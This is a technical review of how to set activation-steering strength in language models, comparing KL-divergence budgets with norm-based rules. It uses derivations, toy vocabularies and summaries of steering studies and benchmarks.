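# Calibrating activation steering strength by KL divergence from unsteered outputs

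## Steering strength, KL divergence and how one produces the other

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without changing its weights. It adds a vector to the model's internal state as the model runs, which can shift the output into French, make it more cheerful or make the model flatter people less. Most research has focused on the vector's direction, and people often choose its size by trying a few values and reading the results. A more principled method is to measure how far the steered model's predictions have moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and adjust the vector's size until the divergence reaches a chosen value.

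### What the vector changes

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. In a model with eight billion parameters, the list typically has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, a matrix converts the list into logits, which are scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to give a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

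A steering vector has the same dimension as the residual stream. The usual way to make one is to run the model on texts that show some trait and on texts that lack it, average the hidden states in each group, and subtract one average from the other, which gives a mean-difference vector. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates this with safe and malicious prompts about code. Steering replaces the hidden state $h$ with $h + cv$, where $v$ is the vector and $c$ is the steering strength.

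If $c$ is too small, the probabilities move but the output looks the same, because tokens that express the trait stay so unlikely that the model hardly ever picks them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that as $c$ grows, the probability of most such tokens rises to a peak and then falls, because a handful of tokens start to take all the probability. They also prove that when $c$ is large enough, the logits settle at values that depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. This happens because transformers rescale the residual stream before computing logits, so a large enough vector outweighs everything else in the stream. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

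Text gets worse well before that extreme. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compares steering with plain prompting across several kinds of behaviour, steered text scored 49.3 for coherence against about 88 for prompted text, and its relevance to the topic fell to nearly half. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and storm, steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, but coherence degraded as strength increased. There is therefore a limited range of strengths that steer the text and keep it coherent. That range depends on the prompt as well as the vector, since the peaks that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe come at different strengths in different contexts.

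### Three rules for the size

The simplest rule is to add a vector of fixed length. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, scales the steering vector to length one, multiplies it by a chosen number and adds the result at layer 40 for every token. The steering strength is then the length of the added vector.

A relative norm sets the length of the added steering vector in proportion to the length of the hidden state. The Typhoon experiment tested eight values between 0.05 and 0.5 times the average length of the residual stream at each layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) scale the vector separately for each token. They add $a\lVert h\rVert w$, where $h$ is the token's hidden state and $w$ is a unit vector, so $a = 0.1$ adds a vector one tenth as long as $h$.

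A KL budget is a limit on how much steering may change the model's predictions on neutral text, meaning text unrelated to the trait. The experimenter sets the budget first, then searches for the strength that produces that much change. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) does this for every vector it tests and keeps the behaviour scores out of the search, so that nobody can tune the strength to make a vector look better.

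Suppose two vectors are both meant to make a model more truthful, and one has twice the effect of the other. It may point in a better direction, or it may just be a stronger push that also has twice the effect on everything else. To tell these apart, a comparison has to equalize off-target damage, the harm done to behavior other than truthfulness. Matching the vectors' lengths doesn't do this. Neither does matching their relative lengths, although relative length does adjust for models whose hidden states are unusually long. (Even that adjustment was not enough for Sadeghi and Becker, who ran Google's Gemma at a tenth of the relative strengths they used for Llama and Qwen.) Matching KL on neutral text comes closer because KL measures a change in the model's predictions. It is still a proxy for damage, and Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal KL on neutral sentences need not mean equal disruption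 of any particular task.

### KL divergence, forward and reverse

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the unsteered model gives to token $i$ after some piece of text, and $q_i$ the probability that the steered model gives it after the same text. The forward KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i\,(\log p_i - \log q_i).$$

For each token, take the log of the ratio between the old probability and the new one; then average over tokens, weighting each by its old probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A forward KL of 0.1 nats means that, on a typical token drawn from the unsteered model, the unsteered probability is about 10% higher than the steered one ($e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$), where "typical" is a geometric average. The reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over the steered distribution:

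$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i\,(\log q_i - \log p_i).$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) explains which changes make each one large. Applied to steering, this means that forward KL grows large when steering nearly rules out a token that used to be likely, and reverse KL grows large when steering makes a nearly impossible token likely.

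When KL is very small, the terms of its sum have mixed signs and almost cancel, so rounding errors can swamp the true value. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) demonstrates this in 32-bit arithmetic and notes that lower precision, the normal setting for running large models, makes it worse. KL therefore needs to be computed carefully when testing tiny steering strengths to see how it starts to grow.

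### Why KL grows with the square of the strength

Write $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, and $\delta_i$ for the amount by which steering shifts it. The softmax gives $\log p_i = z_i - A(z)$, where $A(z) = \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. After steering, $\log q_i = z_i + \delta_i - A(z+\delta)$. Subtract the second from the first, average over $p$, and the forward KL is

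$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = A(z+\delta) - A(z) - \sum_i p_i\delta_i = \log\sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i\delta_i .$$

This is exact for a push of any size. Park and colleagues picture the middle expression as the gap between the curved function $A$ and the flat surface that touches it at $z$. Because $A$ is smooth, this gap grows as the square of the distance near $z$.

To get the coefficient, assume the shifts are small. Replace $e^{\delta}$ by $1 + \delta + \delta^2/2$, and $\log(1+x)$ by $x - x^2/2$. The linear terms cancel and leave

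$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12\Big[\sum_i p_i\delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\delta_i\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta).$$

For a small push, KL is half the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. If a push raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and so is KL. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same variance identity and proves the law for reverse KL, with an error on the order of the cube of the push.

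Now put the steering vector in. If it acts on the hidden state immediately before the logits, and $W$ is the matrix that turns that state into logits, then the shifts are $\delta = cWv$. Their variance is $c^2$ times the variance of $Wv$, and the law becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W .$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the formula keeps the same form when the vector is added at an earlier layer, but that $F$ then includes the sensitivity of all the later layers to the vector.

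Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the KL, and a KL budget ten times larger allows only about 3.2 times the strength. Sadeghi and Becker measure a vector's effect at six strengths and interpolate between them in the square root of the KL, which under this law is roughly proportional to strength.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested the law on four models of seven to nine billion parameters. They pushed hidden states along 64 random directions, at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted KL closely tracked the measured KL. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the law for cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next token. They use a simplified model that is assumed to reproduce the probabilities of its training data exactly. Under that assumption, the rise in cross-entropy equals the forward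 KL averaged over contexts, and their theorem has the same coefficient on $c^2$, half the variance. When they steered real models and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, the curve was quadratic only near zero. It flattened out at large strengths, as it must once the output stops depending on the prompt.

The curve is quadratic only near zero, yet the range runs up to 128, probably because random directions have relatively little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva found that a model's sensitivity is concentrated in a few dozen effective dimensions out of several thousand. A random direction mostly misses these dimensions, so a long push along it can still change the logits only slightly. A vector built to change the output can't be pushed as far before the curve stops being quadratic.

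This concentration also makes length a poor measure of strength. For a vector of length one, $v^\top F v$ can be almost anything between zero and the largest eigenvalue of $F$. In GPT-2 Small, which is small enough for an exact computation, Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Practical steering vectors differ by much less than that, but Shafran and Geva still measured 90.4% more output sensitivity along mean-difference vectors than along random ones of equal length. They define sensitivity as $\sqrt{v^\top F v}$ summed over several token positions, and KL scales with its square. If the gap is about the same at each position, the mean-difference vector causes about 3.6 times as much KL as a random vector of the same length. When an experimenter matches lengths and reports that the mean-difference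 vector "does more" than the random one, this is largely because it was applied at a higher strength, as measured by KL.

Luo and colleagues make the argument with a formula. Solve the law for the strength that meets a budget $\kappa$, and it comes out as $c \approx \sqrt{2\kappa / v^\top F v}$. Let $s$ be a score for the behaviour of interest and $\nabla s$ the direction in which it climbs fastest. The change in the score is then

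$$\Delta s \approx c\,v^\top\nabla s = \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}} .$$

With $\kappa$ fixed, rescaling $v$ has no effect. Two vectors can then differ only in how much of the desired change they produce per unit of total change in the output, which is what a comparison of directions should measure.

### A vocabulary of three words

As a toy example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three words and, after "The soup was", gives "hot" probability 0.7, "cold" 0.2 and "salty" 0.1. Steering acts directly on the logits in this example. In each of the first three rows below, it raises a single logit by 1, so those three steering vectors have the same length.

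| Logit raised by 1 | Probabilities afterwards | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Half-variance approximation | Strength for 0.01 nats (approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 0.864, 0.091, 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| "cold" | 0.521, 0.405, 0.074 | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.35 |
| "salty" | 0.597, 0.171, 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| all three | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no finite value |

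For "hot", the exact forward KL is $\log(0.7e + 0.3) - 0.7 = 0.090$. The shift is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and half the variance gives an estimate of 0.105. For "salty", the variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so the estimate is 0.045, while the exact value is 0.059.

Pushing "hot" produces about one and a half times as much KL divergence as pushing "salty", even though the two pushes have the same length. Raising all three logits equally is the longest push in the table, with a length of 1.73, but it has no effect because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

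The approximation is unreliable at a shift of 1. It gives "hot" the largest KL divergence of the three words, when "cold" actually has the largest. It is more accurate at realistic KL targets. For a target of 0.01 nats, it gives a strength of 0.31 for "hot" and 0.47 for "salty", and the exact forward KL at those strengths is 0.0096 and 0.0113. A search that measures KL directly, as Luo and colleagues' does, avoids this remaining error.

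In the reverse KL column, "hot" and "salty" have nearly the same values, 0.074 and 0.073. An experimenter matching pushes by reverse KL would therefore treat the two as equal, whereas matching by forward KL would mean turning "hot" down. The two directions of KL share the same quadratic term, so the disagreement fades as the KL budget shrinks, though it is still present at 0.1 nats.

If the text is instead "Straight off the boil, the soup was", the probabilities might be 0.98 for "hot" and 0.01 for each of the others. Raising the logit of "salty" by 1 now produces a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats under the approximation (0.007 exactly), down from 0.045. The steering is the same, but the model is nearly certain of the next word, so changing the logit of a word with 1% probability has little effect on the distribution. Calibrating on sentences like this one, with a limit of 0.01 nats measured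 exactly, would give a strength of about 1.16. On the earlier sentence, that strength produces about 0.08 nats, eight times the limit.

### What a KL calibration has to settle

Luo and colleagues describe their budget as conditional on the prompts, the number of tokens and the model. A figure in nats only means something together with a set of choices, and published studies make them differently:

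- The direction of KL. Sadeghi and Becker use forward KL, as do Luo and colleagues; Entesari and colleagues use reverse. Either one is weak at the bottom of the distribution, because it weights each log-ratio by probability; *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes KL as blind to large relative changes on unlikely tokens. If steering makes a token ten times likelier, from 0.0001 to 0.001, and scales the others down to fit, the forward KL is 0.0007 nats and the reverse 0.0014. Either would pass unnoticed inside a budget of 0.1, whatever the token was.
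- The text. Sadeghi and Becker take 200 sentences from Wikipedia, while Luo and colleagues use a bank of neutral prompts that shares nothing with their behavioural data. The soup example is the reason to care: text with predictable continuations makes every push look cheap.
- The token positions at which the vector acts. It may go in at every token, only after the prompt, or from the prompt's last token onward. A vector that also alters the reading of the prompt has more ways to change the answer than one that starts later.
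- The horizon, or how many predictions count. Sadeghi and Becker look at the single next token after each sentence. Luo and colleagues cover 16 tokens. Over more than one token it also matters who wrote the intervening text. The KL of a whole answer is a sum of per-token values, averaged over text from the unsteered model for forward KL and over text from the steered model for reverse KL. Text from the unsteered model is simpler to use, because the same text serves for every strength, but it gives little weight to sentences that the steered model drifts into and the original would hardly ever have started.
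- The averaging. A mean over sentences can hide the costly ones. Take nine sentences like the one about boiling soup and one like the plain one, and raise "salty" by 1 in all of them. The mean forward KL is 0.012 nats, and the plain sentence alone accounts for 0.059. An experimenter who cares about the worst case would want a high percentile or a maximum instead.
- The budget itself. Luo and colleagues accept anything from 0.09 to 0.11 nats, which in the toy vocabulary is roughly the cost of taking "hot" from 0.70 to 0.86. Sadeghi and Becker name no universal figure. They take whatever KL the mean-difference vector produces at a relative norm of 0.1 (0.01 for Gemma), separately for each model and concept. That puts all the directions within one model on the same footing. It does not put the three models on a common one, since each has its own budget, and the budgets come from the relative-norm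 rule that KL was meant to replace.

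## Setting strength by vector length or activation size

Setting steering strength by the vector's length avoids nearly all the choices that a KL budget requires, including the prediction horizon, the direction of KL and often the reference text. The difficulty is finding a unit in which a given length corresponds to the same strength at layer 5 as at layer 40, or in Llama as in Qwen.

### Why a fixed length fades with depth

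Hidden states get longer as they pass through a model. A 2023 blog post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, reports growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL and shows exponential growth in a range of other models. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, so its residual stream grows roughly eightfold. A vector 40% as long as the hidden state near the first layer is only 5% as long near the last. The post's favoured explanation is that a layer can't easily cancel what earlier layers wrote, but can overshadow it by writing something slightly larger.

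The vector's share of the state matters because each layer normalizes the hidden state, rescaling it to a standard size, before reading it. Let $w$ be a vector of length one, $a$ the relative norm and $u = h/\lVert h\rVert$ the direction of the hidden state. After steering and rescaling, the state is

$$\frac{h + a\lVert h\rVert w}{\big\lVert h + a\lVert h\rVert w\big\rVert} = \frac{u + aw}{\lVert u + aw\rVert}.$$

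The length of $h$ has cancelled. If the vector is added just before the final normalization, the length also cancels from the logits, and the small-push law becomes $\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 a^2\, w^\top G w$, where $G$ is the Fisher matrix for pushes measured in relative norm and depends only on the direction of $h$. Relative norm therefore corrects for the size of the hidden state but not for $w^\top G w$, the output's sensitivity to the steering direction. At earlier layers, even the correction for size is only approximate, because the later layers add their own outputs to a stream whose length still matters.

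Several recent papers measure strength this way. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests relative norms from 0 to 1 because one fixed strength would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. This unit only works for methods that add a vector. Some of the paper's baselines instead rotate hidden states or interpolate between two versions of them, so their strengths must be given as angles or interpolation weights. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses relative norm to compare models of different sizes, since bigger models have hidden states with larger norms.

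*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports relative norms but chooses strengths by their effects on behaviour and benchmark scores. Raj steered four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. In each case, Raj chose the strength with the largest behavioural effect among those that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings passed when Raj checked both the effect and the limit on fresh questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7% passed. The usable range varied with the behaviour, layer and model, so converting strengths to a common unit did not give one safe value for all of them.

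When a vector goes in at many layers at once, each layer needs its own strength. One formula is

$$c_\ell = k\,\frac{\mu_\ell}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the mean length of the hidden state at layer $\ell$ over a few calibration prompts, $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, and $k$ is a multiplier shared by all layers. The vector itself has length one. The $\sqrt d$ comes from geometry: a hidden state of length $\mu$ typically has a component of about $\mu/\sqrt d$ along a randomly chosen direction. With $k = 1$, the push is about as large as the component the state would have along the vector by chance. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is a relative norm of 1/64, or 1.6%, and over sixteen layers the added vectors come to at most a quarter of the state's length. Within one model, $\sqrt d$ is just a constant. Between models, it gives wider ones a smaller relative push, which the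 normalization argument doesn't justify.

### Whose length to use

The formula above uses an average length, while other methods scale the vector by each token's own length. The two approaches give similar results if hidden states at a layer have similar lengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured the variation in length as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the last token of a prompt, it was 8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but across all prompt tokens it was 140% and 479%.

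Much of that difference comes from the first token. In Llama and Qwen models it acts as an attention sink, a position that later tokens attend to almost regardless of its content, and its hidden state can be extremely long. In a 100-token prompt, a first-token hidden state about 90 times as long as the others would be enough to produce a variation of 479%. It would also nearly double the mean length, so calibrating to an average over all tokens would push ordinary tokens almost twice as hard as intended. Scaling by each token's own length avoids this, but gives the first token a huge push. In Gemma-2-9B-it, an average is unreliable even without the first token, because last-token lengths vary by 53%.

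*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers how a vision-language model judges hazards, uses the length of the mean-difference vector as its unit instead. One unit is the average difference between the model's activations on frightening scenes and on neutral ones. At the layers in question, the hidden states had norms of about 244 to 391, and the vectors had norms of about 33 to 59. *FearCaut-Qwen* rejects relative norm because adding a vector as long as the hidden state would have moved the activations about seven times further than any contrast in the data. This is a good argument against a relative norm of 1, but by the same figures one unit equals a relative norm of about 0.14 or 0.15, which is an ordinary setting.

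The mean difference also has a weakness as a unit of steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that averaging shortens the vector when the differences from individual training examples point in different directions. Two equally long differences that point in opposite directions, for example, average to zero. Adding the mean difference once therefore steers the model less when the data are inconsistent. Rescaling every vector to length one removes this effect, but the model is then steered at full strength along a direction that may be mostly noise.

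### Standard deviations and an early use of KL

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tried to make Meta's LLaMA-7B more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The researchers multiplied each length-one vector by the standard deviation of that head's activations along the vector and by a strength that was the same for every head. A strength of 1 therefore moved a head's output by one standard deviation. Li and colleagues measured this standard deviation, whereas the $\mu/\sqrt d$ formula estimates a similar quantity by assuming that hidden states spread evenly in all directions.

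They had no theory of the best strength, so they tried a range of values. To see how far each setting moved the model from its original behaviour, they measured the KL between its predictions with and without steering on ordinary web text. They set no KL budget, but they reported these results for the best strength they found in each direction:

| Direction | Strength, in standard deviations | Truthful × informative score | KL |
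|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Found without labels | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Weights of a truthfulness classifier | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

At 20 standard deviations, the mean-difference direction produced more than thirteen times as much KL as the random direction. The direction found without labels, at 5 standard deviations, produced three times as much KL as the random direction did at 20. KL also depends on the choice of components. When Li and colleagues steered individually selected entries from across the heads, instead of whole heads, KL reached 1.95 at only 15 standard deviations.

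The KL values also affect how the scores compare. The mean difference gained 11.8 points, nearly three times the classifier direction's 4.3. Under the quadratic law, lowering the mean difference's strength to about 9.4 would reduce its KL to 0.06, matching the classifier direction. If the gain shrank in proportion to strength, it would be about 5.6 points, only slightly more than the classifier direction's. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from stronger steering. However, the mean difference does tolerate stronger steering better, since Li and colleagues tuned each direction separately and the classifier direction did best at a strength of 15.

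### Matching the angle

Adding a vector turns the hidden state towards the vector and changes the state's length. Aparin and Gaintseva separated these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using mean-difference vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They steered at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

They matched interventions by the cosine of the angle between the steered hidden state and the vector. A cosine of 0 means the two are perpendicular, and a cosine of 1 means they point the same way. Some methods reached the target cosine at every token. Others used one setting for all tokens, which Aparin and Gaintseva adjusted until the average cosine met the target. If the hidden state starts out perpendicular to the vector, simple trigonometry converts their four targets into relative norms:

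| Target cosine | Relative norm needed | Length of the state after plain addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.005 times the original |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 times |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 times |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 times |

They measured damage by accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower is better. The cleanest comparison is between spherical steering, which rotates the state without changing its length, and a form of addition that reaches the same angle at every token but lets the state grow. The two performed about equally at low cosines. At high cosines, keeping the original length led to much higher perplexity and often a larger drop in MMLU accuracy.

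They then varied the length while holding the angle fixed. At a cosine of 0.7, making the state 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. That was the largest increase they tried, so a longer state might do better. The effect occurs only with strong steering, where the added vector is about as long as the state.

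They explain this by saying that a longer state has more capacity, which leaves room for the rest of the context alongside the steered concept. A more mechanical explanation is also possible. The next layer normalizes its input, so it receives the same values at either length. It then adds the output it computed from this distorted input to the stream, and a given output changes a longer stream less. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

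When every token received the same added vector, restoring each hidden state's original length afterwards made little difference. Rotating every token by the same angle, which also preserves length, led to much higher perplexity at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to how the methods distribute the change across tokens. The attention sink may be part of the reason, since adding a fixed vector hardly turns its very long hidden state, while a fixed rotation turns it as much as any other.

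Length and angle together still don't determine the damage, because the output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and rotated the remaining part of the hidden state. Perplexity rose least when they rotated it towards random directions and most when they rotated it towards directions along which hidden states vary a lot.

### What theory predicts about the coefficient

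In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the vocabulary divides into groups of tokens, one group per concept. Because the model reproduces its training probabilities exactly, each logit is the log of a probability plus a constant. A mean-difference vector raises the logit of token $i$ by $M_i$, up to a constant shared by all tokens. $M_i$ is the token's average log-probability after texts that express the concept, minus its average after texts that don't. At strength $c$ the probabilities become

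$$p_i(c) = \frac{p_i\,e^{cM_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{cM_j}}, \qquad \frac{d\log p_i(c)}{dc} = M_i - \bar M(c),$$

where $\bar M(c)$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. A token becomes more likely while its $M_i$ is above that average, and less likely once the average overtakes it. The average only rises as $c$ grows, so each token has at most one peak. The token with the highest $M$ keeps gaining, and the one with the lowest keeps losing.

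Suppose a joy vector acts on three words: "ecstatic", with probability 0.01 and $M = 3$; "glad", with probability 0.09 and $M = 2$; and "tired", with probability 0.90 and $M = 0$. The probability of "glad" peaks at 52% at a strength of about 1.7. At a strength of 3, it is down to 31%, and "ecstatic" has 69%. The location of the peak depends on the initial probabilities as well as on $M$, so it varies by context. No fixed strength, however it is normalized, therefore reaches the same point on the probability curve for every prompt.

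The theory also predicts that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it, and that the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven language models and twelve concepts. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted, and cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero in every model, as the quadratic law requires. They also used another language model to judge how often a concept appeared in generated text. This frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases punctuation came to dominate and the text degenerated. $M$ correctly predicted which tokens dominate at high strength when the final layer was steered, but generally not when intermediate layers were. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curves, but not the best strength at the layers people usually steer.

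To choose a strength in practice, they suggest first finding the point where the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that most expresses the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a threshold. This threshold constrains the model's output, much like a KL budget.

### Do equal lengths change the output equally?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared the logits that vectors of equal length produce. They tested five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and reported the ratio

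$$R = \frac{\lVert \ell(v) - \ell(v + v_\perp)\rVert}{\lVert \ell(v) - \ell(v_{\text{rand}})\rVert},$$

where $\ell(v)$ is the list of logits when the model is steered with $v$. The vector $v_\perp$ is random but perpendicular to $v$, and $v_{\text{rand}}$ is another random vector; all three have the same length. $R$ ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that perpendicular additions disturb the logits 27–53% less than random directions do.

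The ratio doesn't support that conclusion, because its numerator measures the effect of adding a vector to $v$, while its denominator measures the effect of replacing $v$ with a random vector. Replacement both removes $v$ and adds the random vector. Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so replacement changes the hidden state by about $\sqrt2$ times as much as addition does. If every direction affected the logits equally, $R$ would be about 0.71. The values for Qwen run from 0.67 to 0.73.

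Their other measurements support this reading. If the effects of $v$ and a random vector are unrelated, the square of their combined effect should equal the sum of the squares of their separate effects. For formality in Llama, $v$ shifted the logits by 119.1 and $v_\perp$ shifted them by 64.4, which predicts a denominator of 135.4, compared with a measured value of 136.6. The prediction is within about 7% of the measured value in nine of the ten cases and within 15% in the other.

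The separate effects of $v$ and $v_\perp$ are a better test of whether equal lengths change the output equally. In Qwen the effects were nearly equal, with the steering vector shifting the logits between 0.96 and 1.17 times as far as the perpendicular vector. In Llama it shifted them between 1.18 and 1.85 times as far. KL grows with the square of the logit shifts, so at a ratio of 1.85 it would be roughly 3.4 times as large, close to the factor of 3.6 implied by Shafran and Geva's measurements.

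That conversion is rough because distance between logits gives rare and likely tokens equal weight and includes shifts common to all tokens, which don't affect the softmax output. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured the perpendicular vector's effect in a model already steered by $v$. Even so, the Llama results show that vectors of equal length don't necessarily change the output equally. In Qwen, a random perpendicular vector moved the logits about as far as the steering vector did, which is a problem for the paper's argument that most directions have almost no effect on the output.

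### What norm rules do well

Norm rules take almost no compute to apply. Scaling by the length of each token's activation vector takes one length calculation and one multiplication while the model runs, and it needs no reference text. Using a layer's average length takes one pass over a few prompts. KL calibration requires running the steered model at several trial strengths, and the resulting strength depends on the text used.

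Setting a relative norm also limits the change at every token. At 0.1, steering can't turn the hidden state by more than about 6 degrees or change its length by more than 10%, whatever the prompt. Setting an average KL doesn't guarantee either limit. The difference is greatest for vectors that barely affect the predictions, such as some random controls. Scaling such a vector to meet a KL budget can take the hidden state far outside its usual range. Experimenters can prevent this by capping the relative norm alongside the KL budget.

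## KL as a cut-off for rejecting interventions

The simplest way to use KL is as a cut-off. The experimenter tries many combinations of layer and strength, discards every one whose KL on neutral text exceeds a limit, and keeps the remaining combination that does best on the target behaviour. KL doesn't affect that final choice, so a combination at 0.09 nats has no disadvantage against one at 0.01 if both are within the limit.

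### The search in SteeringSafety

*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark later renamed SteeringSafety, chooses interventions this way. It compares five steering methods on three main models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). Each method has five targets: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, intrinsic hallucination (contradicting a text in the prompt) and extrinsic hallucination (getting facts wrong without such a text). The benchmark runs one search for each combination of method, model and target, 75 in all. It then tests each chosen intervention on behaviours outside its target, such as sycophancy, moral judgment, political views and reasoning.

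A search covers every second layer from a quarter to four fifths of the way through the model. Three of the methods, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a unit vector multiplied by a nonzero whole number from −3 to 3. In Llama, which has 32 layers, this gives nine layers and 54 combinations of layer and coefficient for each method. The other two methods, DIM and ACE, set the hidden state's component along a direction to a fixed value. They have no coefficient, so only the layer varies.

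For each candidate, Siu and colleagues compute KL at the last token of each of 171 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. They discard candidates whose average KL exceeds 0.1 and keep the one with the best validation score on the target from the rest. The 0.1 limit follows Arditi and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The check needs only one prediction per instruction and no generated text, correct answers or judge.

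### What changes without the check

Siu and colleagues repeated the searches without the KL check. They measured side effects as "entanglement", the root-mean-square change in scores on behaviours they weren't steering. Removing the check made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. Entanglement counts improvements as well as harm, though harmful changes made up 84% of it in their main results.

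Their published settings show where the difference came from. In 57 of the 75 searches, the same layer and coefficient won with and without the check. The other 18 were unevenly spread:

| Model | Choices that changed, methods that add a vector (15 searches) | Choices that changed, DIM and ACE (10 searches) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 1 |

A few of these changes are probably noise. For CAA on extrinsic hallucination in Qwen, the best validation score fell from 0.140 to 0.135 after the check was removed. Removing it only adds candidates, so the best score can't fall unless scores vary between runs.

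In other cases, the KL check made a large difference. For PCA on intrinsic hallucination in Llama, selection with the check gave layer 14 with a coefficient of 1 and a validation score of 0.493. Without the check, it gave the same layer with a coefficient of 3 and a score of 0.655.

In Qwen and Gemma, the KL check hardly affected the methods that add a vector, probably because a vector of length 3 is a very weak push in those models. Judging by the hidden-state lengths that *FearCaut-Qwen* reports for a Qwen vision-language model, a coefficient of 3 would be a relative norm of only about 1%. In 17 of the 30 searches with these methods in Qwen and Gemma, the winning coefficient was 3 or −3, the edge of the range, and removing the check changed none of the 17. The range was limiting the strength, and a KL cut-off can't correct for that because it can only reject strong candidates, not strengthen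 weak ones. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) avoids this problem by searching a separate range for each model. Its cut-off is based on repetition and allows at most 5% of outputs to get stuck in a loop.

A KL cut-off can also reject every candidate intervention. When Siu and colleagues used DIM to steer refusal in Gemma, no layer passed the cut-off. DIM has no adjustable strength that they could lower, so they left that case out of DIM's average.

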